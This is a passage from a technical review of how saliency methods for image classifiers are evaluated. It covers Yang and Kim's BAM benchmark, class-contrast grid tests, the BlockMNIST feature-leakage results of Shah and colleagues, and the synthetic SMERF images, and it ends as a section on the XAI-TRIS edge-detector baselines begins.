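ResNet18 averages each of its last feature maps over all positions and passes the averages to a single dense layer. Guided backpropagation blocks any feature map with a negative weight to the class. The baboon could therefore disappear from the saliency map because fine-tuning removed the features that respond to it, or because those features remain but now have negative weights to the class.

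Either way, the results count against Nie and colleagues' broader conclusion that guided backpropagation is in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. Fine-tuning changed which photograph mattered, and the map changed accordingly. A map that partially copies the image can still be informative if training on the task determines which part it copies.

Two existing procedures could show which layers remove the baboon from the saliency map. Following Nie and colleagues, an experimenter could randomize only the dense layer of the fine-tuned network. If the baboon returned to the map, the dense layer had been removing it. Zheng and colleagues instead started the backward pass at a middle layer, using that layer's activations as the signal. In their VGG16, the branches behind a bird then reappeared, so the layers above had removed them. Repeating this at each layer of the fine-tuned ResNet18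 would show how far into the network the backward pass can start before the baboon disappears from the map.

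## Two trained models, or two classes, compared on the same image

Training changes a network in many ways, so a saliency method can pass a comparison with an untrained network just by picking up the general effects of training. Comparing two networks trained on different tasks, as Yona and Greenfeld did with their digit-and-shape networks, is a stricter test, and comparing two classes on the same network and image is stricter still.

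### Why a method can pass one comparison and fail the next

Suppose an image shows a dog and a cat among trees, under a plain sky. One network has learned to name scenes and another to name animals. Four kinds of saliency method would mark these parts of the image:

| What the map depends on | Untrained network | Scene network, "forest" | Animal network, "dog" | Animal network, "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
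| The image alone | Everything | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| What trained early layers let through | Everything | Dog, cat, trees | Dog, cat, trees | Dog, cat, trees |
| What the network learned to use | Everything | Trees | Dog, cat | Dog, cat |
| The evidence for one class | Everything | Trees | Dog | Cat |

A saliency method that marks whatever the early layers let through passes the comparison with an untrained network, because training removes the sky from its map. But it gives both trained networks the same map, so it can't show which of them relies on the trees. A method that marks everything the network learned to use can show that, though its maps for "dog" and "cat" are the same, so it can't explain why the network predicted one over the other.

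If a test only checks whether the map changes, a method that passes a stricter comparison also passes the weaker ones. When two trained networks give different maps, an untrained network's map can match at most one of them. When one network gives different maps for "dog" and "cat", swapping the final-layer weights of those two classes produces a second network whose "dog" map is the first network's "cat" map, so a class-specific map has to depend on the weights. Because a map can change in the wrong places, the benchmarks for these comparisons also measure where the saliency falls.

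### Objects pasted onto scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) compared two trained networks on a large scale. They built their benchmark, BAM, by pasting objects cut out of MSCOCO photographs onto scene photographs from MiniPlaces. They scaled each object to between a third and a half of the scene image and placed it at random.

The images combine ten object classes, such as dog, bird and backpack, with ten scene classes, such as bamboo forest, bedroom and corn field. Each of the 100 object-scene pairs has 1,000 images, so the object carries no information about the scene. Yang and Kim left out scenes that already contained one of the ten kinds of object.

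Each image has an object label and a scene label. They trained an object network on the object labels and a scene network on the scene labels, both ResNet50s that started from ImageNet weights. To check what each network relied on, they removed the object or replaced the scene with grey:

| Test images | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object on scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
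| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10%. The object is clearly the target for one network and a distractor for the other, so the reference maps are better justified than those for Yona and Greenfeld's pairs of photographs.

### The model contrast score

Yang and Kim keep only the positive values of each saliency map and rescale them to between 0 and 1. Write $e_p(f,x)$ for the resulting saliency of pixel $p$ in image $x$ for network $f$, and $c$ for the set of pixels that belong to the object. The object's average saliency in one image is

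$$g(f,x)=\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{p\in c}e_p(f,x)$$

and $G(f)$ is the average of $g(f,x)$ over the images that the network classifies correctly. The model contrast score is

$$\text{MCS}=G(f_{\text{object}})-G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

For example, suppose an object covers four pixels. The object network's map gives them 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.75. The scene network's map gives them 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, which average 0.20. If the averages on a second image are 0.65 and 0.30, then $G$ is 0.70 for the object network and 0.25 for the scene network, and the model contrast score is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45. An edge detector gives the object the same saliency for both networks, so it scores 0.

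Because the score is a difference, a method that always returns a blank map gets 0. It would get a perfect score if the benchmark only measured how low the saliency on the object was in the scene network.

The score still depends on how bright a method's maps tend to be. A gradient map often has a few very bright specks, so after rescaling most of its pixels are close to 0. If the object's pixels average 0.10 in the object network's map and 0.02 in the scene network's map, the score is only 0.08, even though the object is five times as bright in the first map. A method can therefore score low because its maps are sparse, even if they distinguish the networks.

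### A dog in some of the scene classes

The benchmark also has a graded version, for which Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks. For the first, they pasted a dog into every image of one scene class, bamboo forest. For the second they did so in two classes, and so on up to all ten. The dog reveals the label when only bamboo forests contain one, but it becomes less informative as more classes include it, and is uninformative once all ten do.

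They measured how much each network relied on the dog by removing it from the bamboo forest test images:

| Scene classes with a dog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the dog (%) | 97 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 95 |
| Accuracy without the dog (%) | 78 | 77 | 81 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |

Yang and Kim write that the drop in accuracy generally shrinks as the dog becomes more common. The numbers look more like a single step, with a drop of 14 to 21 points when dogs appear in up to six classes and almost none from seven onwards. They computed the model contrast score between each network and the one trained with dogs in all ten classes, and correlated these scores with the drop in accuracy. A high correlation therefore mostly shows that a method separates the first six networks from the last four,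 and is weak evidence that it can detect finer differences.

### Two scores for a single network

The benchmark's other two scores compare two images on one network. The input dependence rate uses the scene network. It is the share of images in which the region where the object was pasted gets less saliency with the object than with the original scenery. The object is uninformative, so it should usually get less. Random regions score about 50%.

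Yang and Kim measure the input independence rate by pasting a dog into a scene and adjusting the dog's pixels until the network's class scores are almost the same with and without it. The rate is the share of images in which the average saliency of the region the dog covers differs by less than 10% between the two versions. They regard a larger difference as a mistake, because the dog has almost no effect on the output.

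That doesn't quite follow, because some of the dog's pixels might raise a score by 3 while others lower it by 3. A correct map would then show both effects, but Yang and Kim discard negative values, so they would count only the increase and mark the method wrong.

### How the methods did

Yang and Kim present most scores as bar charts, so the table ranks the methods. TCAV, which Kim helped invent, gives a single score instead of a map. It finds a direction in the network's activations that separates images with dogs from images without them, and the score measures how much that direction matters to a class.

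| Method | Object network against scene network | Dog in a varying share of classes | The two single-network scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Largest contrast | Follows the accuracy drop most closely | Not applicable |
| Grad-CAM | Second largest | Follows it almost as closely | In the top two on both |
| SmoothGrad | Third largest | Changes much less | Below the top two |
| Gradient map | Low | Changes much less | In the top two on both |
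| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Below SmoothGrad | Change much less | Below the top two |
| Guided backpropagation | Below SmoothGrad | Hardly changes | Below the top two |

Guided backpropagation did poorly throughout. In the graded version, its maps kept showing the dog's edges however uninformative the dog became. When Yang and Kim added a dog that didn't affect the output, the dog stood out in the maps from guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and integrated gradients.

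These results are hard to reconcile with Yona and Greenfeld's, where guided backpropagation marked the digit for one trained network and the shape for the other. Yona and Greenfeld showed a few examples, which may have been unusually clear, while Yang and Kim averaged the contrast between the object and scene networks over 10,000 images. The images may matter too, since a pasted object has a sharp outline that edge filters respond to. Both BAM networks started with filters that already responded to dogs, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Yona and Greenfeld's fine-tuned ResNet18 also started with such filters.

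Zheng and colleagues point out that methods of this family have detected spurious correlations, such as a dog whose presence predicts the scene. This is compatible with the BAM results. If a map shows everything that passes through the convolutional layers, it will show the dog whether or not the network relies on it. Someone debugging the network would find the real fault along with many false alarms.

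A method that fails this comparison is a poor guide to whether a network relies on a particular object, though the method may still depend on the weights. The low contrast of the gradient map may come partly from its sparseness.

### Another class on the same image

A proper comparison of two classes requires an image with evidence for both. Sixt and colleagues used ordinary photographs, on which a saliency map could change with the class but usually had no second object to highlight.

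Selvaraju and colleagues used photographs containing exactly two labelled object categories and asked people which category each map was meant to explain. They collected nine answers for each of 90 image-category pairs. People were right 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation, 53.33% with deconvolution and 61.23% with Guided Grad-CAM. Guessing would give 50%, so the guided backpropagation maps did not help people identify the category.

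However, the maps for different classes aren't quite identical. *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019) argues that guided backpropagation maps contain some information about the class and proposes a way to enhance it, but without that enhancement the difference won't help someone looking at the map.

Rao and colleagues used grids of four photographs, each from a different class, which make the comparison measurable. If saliency is spread evenly over the grid, the photograph of the chosen class receives a share of 0.25.

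*How to Probe* (2025) uses the same grids and computes a map for each of the four classes. The average score then tests whether the maps are class-specific. Suppose a method always puts 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its positive saliency on the four photographs, whatever the class. Its four scores are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.25. Every method that ignores the class has this average, however uneven its maps are, because the shares of each map add up to 1. An average above 0.25 therefore shows that the maps depend on the class.

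Guided backpropagation scored close to 0.25 at the pixel level. Rao and colleagues also computed maps at the last convolutional layer, as Grad-CAM does. ResNet18 averages over all positions after this layer, so each position gets an equal share of the gradient. Guided backpropagation and the gradient map therefore score 0.25 at that layer on every grid.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, extended the tests to seven convolutional networks, including VGG19 and ResNet152, and found the same trends.

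### The same low score for different reasons

The gradient map also scores close to 0.25 at the level of pixels, although Nie and colleagues found that it changes a great deal with the class. Noise can explain this. Suppose each photograph has two pixels. The map gives the correct photograph $+6$ and $-2$, and each of the other three $+5$ and $-5$. The share of positive saliency on the correct photograph is

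$$\frac{6}{6+5+5+5}\approx 0.29$$

which is barely above chance. But if we average the two pixels in each photograph first, the correct one gets $+2$ and the others get 0, so the score rises to 1.

Rao and colleagues tried this kind of smoothing on integrated gradients and gradient times input, which also score poorly at the pixel level. On VGG11, smoothing integrated gradients over a 257-pixel window raised its score above Grad-CAM's. Smoothing also brought the two methods' rankings of the grids by difficulty closer together. With a 129-pixel window, the rank correlation between their scores rose from 0.34 to 0.80.

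On ResNet18, smoothing helped integrated gradients but not gradient times input. Rao and colleagues suspected the cause was batch normalization, which recentres the values between layers and so scrambles the signs of the contributions. When they added it to VGG11, smoothing stopped helping gradient times input there too.

Smoothing can't raise the average score of a method that ignores the class, because the smoothed maps for the four classes are still the same and their scores still average 0.25. Smoothing could therefore help explain why a method scores poorly. A low grid score without smoothing doesn't prove that a method ignores the class. For guided backpropagation, that conclusion rests mainly on the direct comparisons of maps by Nie and colleagues and by Sixt and colleagues.

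A high grid score also has limits, because a map can pick out the right photograph and still draw the same edges inside it for every class. LRP did well at every layer in the 2023 tests, even though the version Rao and colleagues used counts only positive contributions in the convolutional layers, and Sixt and colleagues had proved that such rules lose information about the class. Sixt and colleagues tested a similar version, which also uses a different rule for the dense layers. They found that on VGG-16 the dense layers could make whole regions brighter or darker but couldn't change which details stood out within them. The grid score rewards changes in the brightness of whole regions, so LRP can score well despite this limitation.

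### When the other photographs can't affect the score

In an ordinary grid, saliency on the wrong photograph may be correct, because that photograph can affect the score. Rao and colleagues show this in a grid with two breeds of dog, where one dog's features affect the score for the other breed. Their DiFull version prevents this by fully disconnecting the photographs. In DiPart, which separates them only partially, the convolutional layers process the whole grid, but each classification layer uses only the feature-map positions that correspond to its own photograph, so neighbouring photographs affect its score only through positions near the border.

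Guided backpropagation gets a near-perfect score on DiFull, and largely the same result on DiPart. But the DiFull score does not measure whether its maps are class-specific. The network's connections alone determine which photograph the maps highlight, so an untrained network would produce the same score.

Failing DiFull is more informative, because any saliency on a disconnected photograph is certainly wrong. Grad-CAM fails because it gives each feature map a single weight for the whole grid. It can therefore show what kind of feature supports a class, but it may also mark instances of that feature that had no effect on the score.

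### The grid in 2025 and 2026

In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Anani, Lorenz and colleagues combined the grid with a test of stability. They added noise to each grid 100 times, computed a map each time, and kept only the pixels that were reliably among the most important. The score is the share of these pixels that fall on the correct photograph.

At the pixel level on ResNet-18, the gradient map scored highest among the methods that work backward from the class score. Guided backpropagation scored lowest, and its maps mainly showed edges, whichever photograph they were in. On two larger networks, Wide ResNet-50-2 and ResNet-152, guided backpropagation was among the highest scorers, but almost none of its pixels were stable enough to keep, so those scores come from a very small part of the map. At the last convolutional layer, guided backpropagation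 and the gradient map were among the most stable methods but located the photograph no better than chance, because their maps there were nearly constant patterns.

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) used the grid on four vision transformers in *DAVE*. These networks split an image into patches and pass information between them. They didn't include guided backpropagation. Gradient times input scored between 30% and 33%, SmoothGrad between 30% and 34%, and integrated gradients between 32% and 40%, against 25% for chance. Their own method, which averages over slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, scored between 51% and 66%. They describe the score as whether the brightest point falls in the right region, not the share of positive saliency, so these percentages may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

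## A digit beside a block that carries no information

In Yona and Greenfeld's two-object tasks, the gradient map appeared to mark only the target. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) found nearly the opposite on a similar task in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* Classifying an image required only one of its two objects, and their networks classified almost every image correctly, but the gradient maps marked both objects.

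### The images and the networks

Each image in BlockMNIST, the dataset by Shah and colleagues, stacks two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. The signal block holds the target, a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST that determines the label. The null block is the distractor and holds the same square with two diagonals in every image. Either block is equally likely to be on top. Shah and colleagues drew the distractor in lines because the objects and backgrounds in real photographs also share edges that, on their own, carry no information about the label.

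Shah and colleagues trained an MLP and a ResNet18, using ordinary training for one version of each and adversarial training for the other. Adversarial training trains the network on images altered slightly in whatever way raises the error most. All the networks reached a test accuracy of 99.99%. When Shah and colleagues blacked out the null block, the predicted class stayed the same on almost every image. This supports the reference map, in which only the digit is bright, much better than an accuracy of 0.77 supports the reference map for the paired photographs.

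### Which block the maps marked

With ordinary training, the gradient maps of both networks marked the null block as well as the digit, but with adversarial training, the maps in the printed examples marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues also measured the share of each map's highest-scoring pixels that fell in the null block. Averaged over the test images, this share was much larger for the networks with ordinary training. The results were the same when the digits were 2 and 4, or 3 and 7, and when the task used all ten digits as classes.

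Five other methods also marked the null block on the ordinary networks: integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, LRP and occlusion. Occlusion slides a small patch over the image and records how much the class score changes at each position.

Shah and colleagues tested on four standard datasets whether the marks are left over from the random initial weights and found no sign of this. The gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them. So the gradient map can easily pass the model randomization test and still mark a distractor.

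Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, measured the effect again with integrated gradients. They squared the values in the null block, added them and took the square root. The result, which should ideally be 0, was 3.66 for an ordinary MLP, 3.42 for a VGG11 and 4.11 for a ResNet-18. Adversarial training lowered the MLP's figure, but not to 0. It was 3.32 when training altered each image in a single step, and 2.31 when training searched for the worst alteration over many steps. These figures don't account for the size of the scores on the digit, however, so a network with smaller scores overall would also get a lower figure.

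### Fixing the digit's position

Shah and colleagues suspected that the random order of the blocks was the cause. They proposed that an image's gradient map marks where the digit is in that image and also where digits are in other images. They call this feature leakage.

BlockMNIST-Top tests this idea by always placing the digit on top and the null block below. On this dataset, the ordinary networks' gradient maps marked the digit and left the null block dark. Since the images contain the same two blocks as before, the null block's appearance alone can't explain the leakage.

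LRP was an exception. On the ordinary ResNet18, it sometimes marked only the null block, and it still marked that block on BlockMNIST-Top. It also marked the null block on the adversarially trained ResNet18, where the other methods had stopped doing so. On the MLP, LRP behaved like the other methods. When only one method marks a block on a given network, the most likely cause is that method or its implementation.

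Fixing the digit's position also changes what the network learns. Networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top, where the digit is always at the top, classified all of its test images correctly, but only about 55% of images with the digit at the bottom. A convolutional network can evidently learn to use absolute position. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the edge of the image, which affects what the filters compute nearby. The half-digit task also kept its evidence in a fixed half of the image, so leakage was less of a risk in that task.

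### A model with six pixels

Shah and colleagues analysed a simplified dataset mathematically. Take images of six pixels. One of the first three is $+1$ or $-1$, and its sign is the label. All the others are 0, and the last three are 0 in every image. Two networks that solve this task are

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(s+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-s),\qquad s=x_1+x_2+x_3$$

$$g(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_i-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-3x_i-1)\big]$$

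A positive score means the label $+1$. The first network adds the three possible positions together before it applies a ReLU. The second has separate units for each position.

| For the image (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | Network $f$ | Network $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient map | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Score after lowering each of the first three pixels by 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

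(One ReLU in $f$ receives exactly 0 here. The table treats it as off, and treating it as on would double all three values in the gradient map.)

The networks give each image in the dataset the same score, but their gradient maps differ. The map of $f$ marks two empty pixels because the signal could have been there, and leaves the last three pixels dark because they never hold a signal. If the signal were always in the first pixel, as in BlockMNIST-Top, $s$ would need only $x_1$ and the map would mark only that pixel.

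Ordinary training favours $f$ because $f$ has a larger margin, which is the score of the correct label on the hardest image when the weights have a fixed overall size. Sharing units between positions increases the margin. When both networks are scaled as the proof requires, $f$ has a margin of 0.25 and $g$ about 0.05. Earlier work had shown that when gradient descent trains an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, any network it converges to has the largest possible margin. Shah and colleagues proved that one such maximum-margin network has an equally large gradient at every position that can hold the signal and zero gradient elsewhere.

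The theorem doesn't exclude other networks with the same margin, but an experiment was consistent with it. On a ten-pixel version with five possible positions, an ordinary network with 10,000 hidden units gave all five positions equal weight. The same architecture, trained adversarially with changes of up to 0.35 per pixel, marked only the signal. The last row of the table suggests that this is because small changes at several positions add up in $f$ and reverse its prediction, while most of them don't affect $g$. Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training leads to a network like $g$, but could not prove it.

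*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) later proved a similar result for a network of finite width. Its images fall into several groups, each with its own feature, and each label covers several groups. Gradient descent makes each hidden unit respond to an average of the features, even though a network with one unit per group would be harder to fool. The features in that paper are at right angles, but the $+1$ and $-1$ signals here are not, so the result supports the explanation without proving it for this dataset.

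The six-pixel model has two weaknesses as an account of BlockMNIST. First, the null block is like an empty candidate position, because a digit occupies the same place in half of the other images. Shah and colleagues instead compare it to the pixels that never hold a signal, where the theorem predicts no gradient. Second, the model can't explain why the other methods leaked. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion would all give the empty pixels of $f$ a value of 0. The real null block contains strokes, and the marks these methods put on it must depend on how the network responds to those strokes.

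### DiffROAR

For real photographs, which have no reference map, Shah and colleagues devised a measure called DiffROAR, based on an older procedure called remove-and-retrain (ROAR). They rank the pixels of each image by the size of the gradient. They then make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the highest-ranked fraction $k$ of each image's pixels, and another that keeps only the lowest-ranked fraction, with all other pixels black. They train a new network on each copy and compare the test accuracies:

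$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy with the top }k-\text{accuracy with the bottom }k$$

If a network reaches 60% accuracy with the top fifth of the pixels and 65% with the bottom fifth, DiffROAR is −5 points, and the pixels with large gradients were less useful. A random ranking gives 0 on average. Retraining is necessary because a network that has never seen mostly black images may misclassify them for that reason alone. Without retraining, the results varied with the architecture.

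They averaged five runs for each setting. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet-10 groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes.

| Dataset and network | DiffROAR, ordinary training | DiffROAR, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, MLP | Positive | Positive, about 10 to 30 points higher at $k=10\%$ |
| Fashion-MNIST, MLP | About the same as a random ranking at most values of $k$ | Positive |
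| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | Negative below about $k=40\%$ | Positive |
| ImageNet-10, ResNet18 | Negative below about $k=40\%$ | Positive |

Three other architectures gave similar results. At $k=20\%$, ordinary DenseNet121, Inception v3 and VGG11 networks scored roughly −5, 2 and 1 points, while adversarial training raised the score to around 15.

These results agree with those on BlockMNIST, since adversarial training improves the gradient map in both experiments. But they are weaker evidence of leakage. If the gradient were only spread over every place where an object might appear, DiffROAR should be near 0, so the negative scores probably have another cause as well. DiffROAR also assumes that the retrained networks rely on the same features as the original one. As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, it can't detect anything if every pixel carries the same information.

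Another problem is that the shape of the blacked-out region can itself reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that this can greatly distort the scores of remove-and-retrain tests. Taking a difference should help somewhat. At $k=50\%$, the two copies black out opposite halves of the pixels, so both shapes hold the same information, but this isn't true at the smaller fractions, where the negative scores occurred.

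### The method's fault or the network's

Whether a mark on the null block is a mistake depends on what the map is supposed to show. If it is supposed to show what the prediction relied on, the mark is a mistake, because blacking out the null block almost never changes the predicted class. Shah and colleagues take this view and call such maps misleading. But the gradient map measures only the network's sensitivity, and in the six-pixel example it does so accurately, because raising the second pixel from 0 to 0.1 raises $f$ from 2 to 2.1.

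The occlusion result suggests that the network is at least partly responsible. Occlusion uses no gradients, so its marks on the null block mean that covering parts of that block changed the class score. This doesn't contradict the check with the block blacked out, which tested only whether the predicted class changed.

Later work mostly treats leakage as a fault in the network. Yang and colleagues reduced it with a new penalty during training, but this lowered the MLP's accuracy from 99.12% to 93.05%. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) corrects a network after training and reports less leakage than after fine-tuning on 20 cleaned images. Both measure their success with integrated gradients, so they assume the saliency method is right.

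Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, measured the network's sensitivity without a saliency method. They added the letter A to MNIST images as a distractor, put noise on either the digit or the letter, and compared how much the output changed. An ordinary ResNet18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this relative difference was much larger in an adversarially trained ResNet18. They suggest, without a rigorous proof, that adversarial training penalizes sensitivity everywhere, and that the network becomes less sensitive to the distractor because losing sensitivity to the digit would reduce accuracy more.

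Including a visible distractor therefore does not guarantee that a correct map will leave it dark. The problem with ordinary MNIST can return, because a trained network may respond to both blocks just as an untrained one does.

Several changes could make the reference map more reliable, but each has a drawback. Fixing the target's position prevents most leakage, but a method that always highlights the top of the image would appear accurate. Adversarial training gives cleaner maps, but a method that works on such a network may fail on the ordinary networks people want to debug. Li and colleagues found that networks learned separate features when each group of images had its own label. By analogy, labels such as "0 on top" and "0 at the bottom" might reduce leakage on BlockMNIST, though neither paper includes this experiment.

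### Why the paired photographs came out differently

Yona and Greenfeld also placed the target at random, so feature leakage should have affected their pairs of photographs, but it did not appear in their examples. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Paired photographs | BlockMNIST | Could it explain the conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Pretrained on ImageNet | Random | Untested |
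| Distractor | Varies from image to image | Always the same drawing | Untested |
| Architecture | ResNet18 | ResNet18 and MLP | Unlikely, since ResNet18 leaked too |
| Number of labels | 5 | 2 | Unlikely, since the ten-digit version leaked too |
| Test accuracy | About 77% | 99.99% | Untested |
| Values considered | Positive saliency | Size of the gradient, without its sign | Untested |
| How the authors judged the maps | By eye | By eye, and by the share of top pixels in the null block | Untested |

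The distractor seems the most promising explanation. Suppose a score is $w_t t+w_d d$, where $t$ is a target pixel and $d$ a distractor pixel. If $d$ is always 1, the second term adds the same amount to every score, so bringing $w_d$ to 0 would do little to reduce errors. If $d$ varies at random, the term adds noise that causes errors, so training should shrink $w_d$. Srinivas and colleagues make the same argument for linear models, where minimizing the squared error gives a pixel unrelated to the label a weight of 0. The null block appears in one of two positions but otherwise never changes. The second photograph in a pair could be any of many woks or baboons, so the network gains much more by learning to ignore it.

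Pretraining might also matter, because filters that already distinguish an espresso from a baboon make it easier to suppress one of them. But pretraining alone isn't enough, because the gradient maps of ImageNet-trained networks barely favoured the correct photograph in Rao and colleagues' grids.

There may also be no conflict, since Yona and Greenfeld judged their maps by eye. A weak or finely scattered response to the second photograph is easy to miss that way, and showing only positive values would hide any negative response.

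Two changes to the BlockMNIST experiment would separate the main explanations for the leakage: fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet18 instead of starting from random weights, and replacing the fixed drawing with a different letter in each image. If the leakage persists after both changes, the remaining possible explanation is the way Yona and Greenfeld judged their maps.

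## Generated images that teach a model a known rule

The ordinary networks trained on BlockMNIST classified almost every image correctly, but their gradient maps marked a block that carried no information. A reference map is correct only if the network learned the rule the designer intended, and overall accuracy is weak evidence that it did. When a program draws the entire image, the designer can add or remove one object at a time and test the network on every combination.

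### Twelve kinds of image

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar built a generator of this kind, SMERF, in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*. Its images have 64 by 64 pixels and a black background, with up to three white objects in random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4. The letter can be A, B or missing, and each box can be present or missing, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, called buckets:

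| | No letter | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No box | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Small box | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Large box | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Both boxes | 10 | 11 | 12 |

A rule then gives each bucket a label. Kim and colleagues tried two simple rules, where one object determines the label, and five complex rules, where several objects do. For each rule, they trained a convolutional network and measured its accuracy separately on new images from each bucket.

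Measuring accuracy separately for each bucket can expose a shortcut that overall accuracy would hide. Suppose the label is 1 only if both boxes are present, but the network detects only the large one. If a large box appears without a small one in only 1% of the images, the network is 99% accurate overall but 0% accurate in buckets 7, 8 and 9, which contain only such images.

### Two rules and their reference maps

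One of the simple rules gives the label 1 if the large box is present and 0 otherwise. In buckets 7 to 12, the large box is the target, and the letter and the small box are distractors. Buckets 1 to 6 have no target, because the evidence for the label is the absence of the large box. After training on 2,000 images per bucket, the network classified every new image correctly in all twelve buckets.

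In one of the complex rules, the presence of a large box determines which other object sets the label. Without a large box, the label is 0 if the letter is A and 1 if it is B. With one, the label is 1 if the small box is also present and 0 if it isn't. Buckets 1 and 4 contain neither a letter nor a large box, so they have no label and are excluded.

| Buckets | Label | Target | Distractor, if present |
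|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 (A, no large box) | 0 | Letter | Small box |
| 3, 6 (B, no large box) | 1 | Letter | Small box |
| 7, 8, 9 (large box only) | 0 | Large box | Letter |
| 10, 11, 12 (both boxes) | 1 | Both boxes | Letter |

This network needed 15,000 training images per bucket. Its accuracy was at least 97.5% in nine of the ten buckets and 91.25% in bucket 12.

### What accuracy in every bucket leaves open

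As with the pairs of photographs, even perfect accuracy in every bucket wouldn't guarantee that the score ignores the distractors. For the complex rule, let $t$ be 1 for a B, −1 for an A and 0 for no letter. Let $l$ and $s$ be 1 if the large and the small box are present, and 0 if not. Suppose a network computes

$$S=t-2l+4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(l+s-1)$$

and outputs the label 1 if $S$ is positive and 0 otherwise. It is right in all ten buckets. In bucket 9, which has a large box and a B, the score is −1. Without the B it would be −2. The letter affects the score even though the rule makes it a distractor there, so a correct saliency map of this network would mark it.

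This matters because 13 of the 15 methods got their lowest score for this rule in bucket 9, and most of them gave more saliency to the letter than to the box. These maps may be wrong, or the network may add up its evidence much as the formula does. Kim and colleagues point out that the generator can produce images that differ in only one object, but the check they report is accuracy. Comparing the network's scores on pairs that differ only in the letter could settle the question by showing whether the letter still has an effect.

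### How the methods scored

The main score is the share of a map's total saliency that falls on the target. Kim and colleagues count a share above 0.5 as a success.

| Method | Average share, simple rules | Average share, complex rules |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT | Above 0.5 | Near 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM | Above 0.5 | Drops further |
| Gradient map, SmoothGrad, deconvolution, guided backpropagation | Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 |

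Results differed widely between buckets, which the averages do not show. On the simple rules, the target's share fell as the number of distractors in the image rose, although the rule stayed the same. Only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded in every bucket with a distractor for both simple rules. On the complex rules, only a version of LRP succeeded in every such bucket for even one rule.

Kim and colleagues also printed integrated gradients maps of the same images for networks trained on different rules. Nearly every object was bright whichever rule the network had learned, so a user could not have worked out the rule from the maps. Yona and Greenfeld also compared trained models, using their digit and shape networks, but here integrated gradients failed to distinguish the networks even though it was one of the best-scoring methods.

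The smaller network could not learn the complex rules, so they required a larger one. The drop between the two columns also appeared with AlexNet and VGG16, which suggests that the change of network did not cause it. Adversarial training, which had cleaned up the gradient maps on BlockMNIST, helped the gradient map and SmoothGrad on the simple rules, but all methods still did worse on the complex ones.

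### Shapes on "Where's Waldo?" pages

The dataset in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, May 2026) has a simple rule but much busier images. It places filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the "Where's Waldo?" picture books. The network has to name the shape, which varies in colour, size, angle and position.

Domeniconi and colleagues give three reasons for treating the background as irrelevant. First, all six classes draw their backgrounds from the same collection, so no scene is associated with a particular shape. In ImageNet, by contrast, some birds appear mostly in front of trees, and a network may use the trees to classify them. Second, the test images have different backgrounds from the training images, so memorizing scenes doesn't help. Third, all the networks reached a test accuracy of about 99%. They conclude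 that any saliency on the background is definitely an error.

That conclusion is too strong. Empty and filled circles differ only in the pixels inside them, which show the background when the circle is empty, so a network needs those pixels to tell the two classes apart. The three reasons show that the background alone can't reveal the class, but a network may still use it together with the shape.

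Domeniconi and colleagues used the dataset to grade evaluation scores, not to rank saliency methods. Researchers rely on such scores for photographs, which have no reference map. They computed maps with ten methods on four networks, measured each map's similarity to the reference map, and checked which evaluation scores agreed best with this similarity.

Average Drop, a widely used score, agreed least. It measures how much the class probability falls when only the highlighted parts of the image stay visible, so a map that highlights everything gets a perfect result. The paper's own score, ARCC, agreed most. It combines three measures: how small the highlighted area is, how stable the map is when the method runs again on the masked image, and ROAD. ROAD compares the effect of removing the highest-ranked pixels with that of removing the lowest-ranked ones. On a second generated dataset, ARCC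 and ROAD did about equally well.

### An edge detector against sixteen methods

A high score against a reference map doesn't show that a saliency method uses the model. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) compared sixteen saliency methods with baselines that don't use the model, including two edge detectors.

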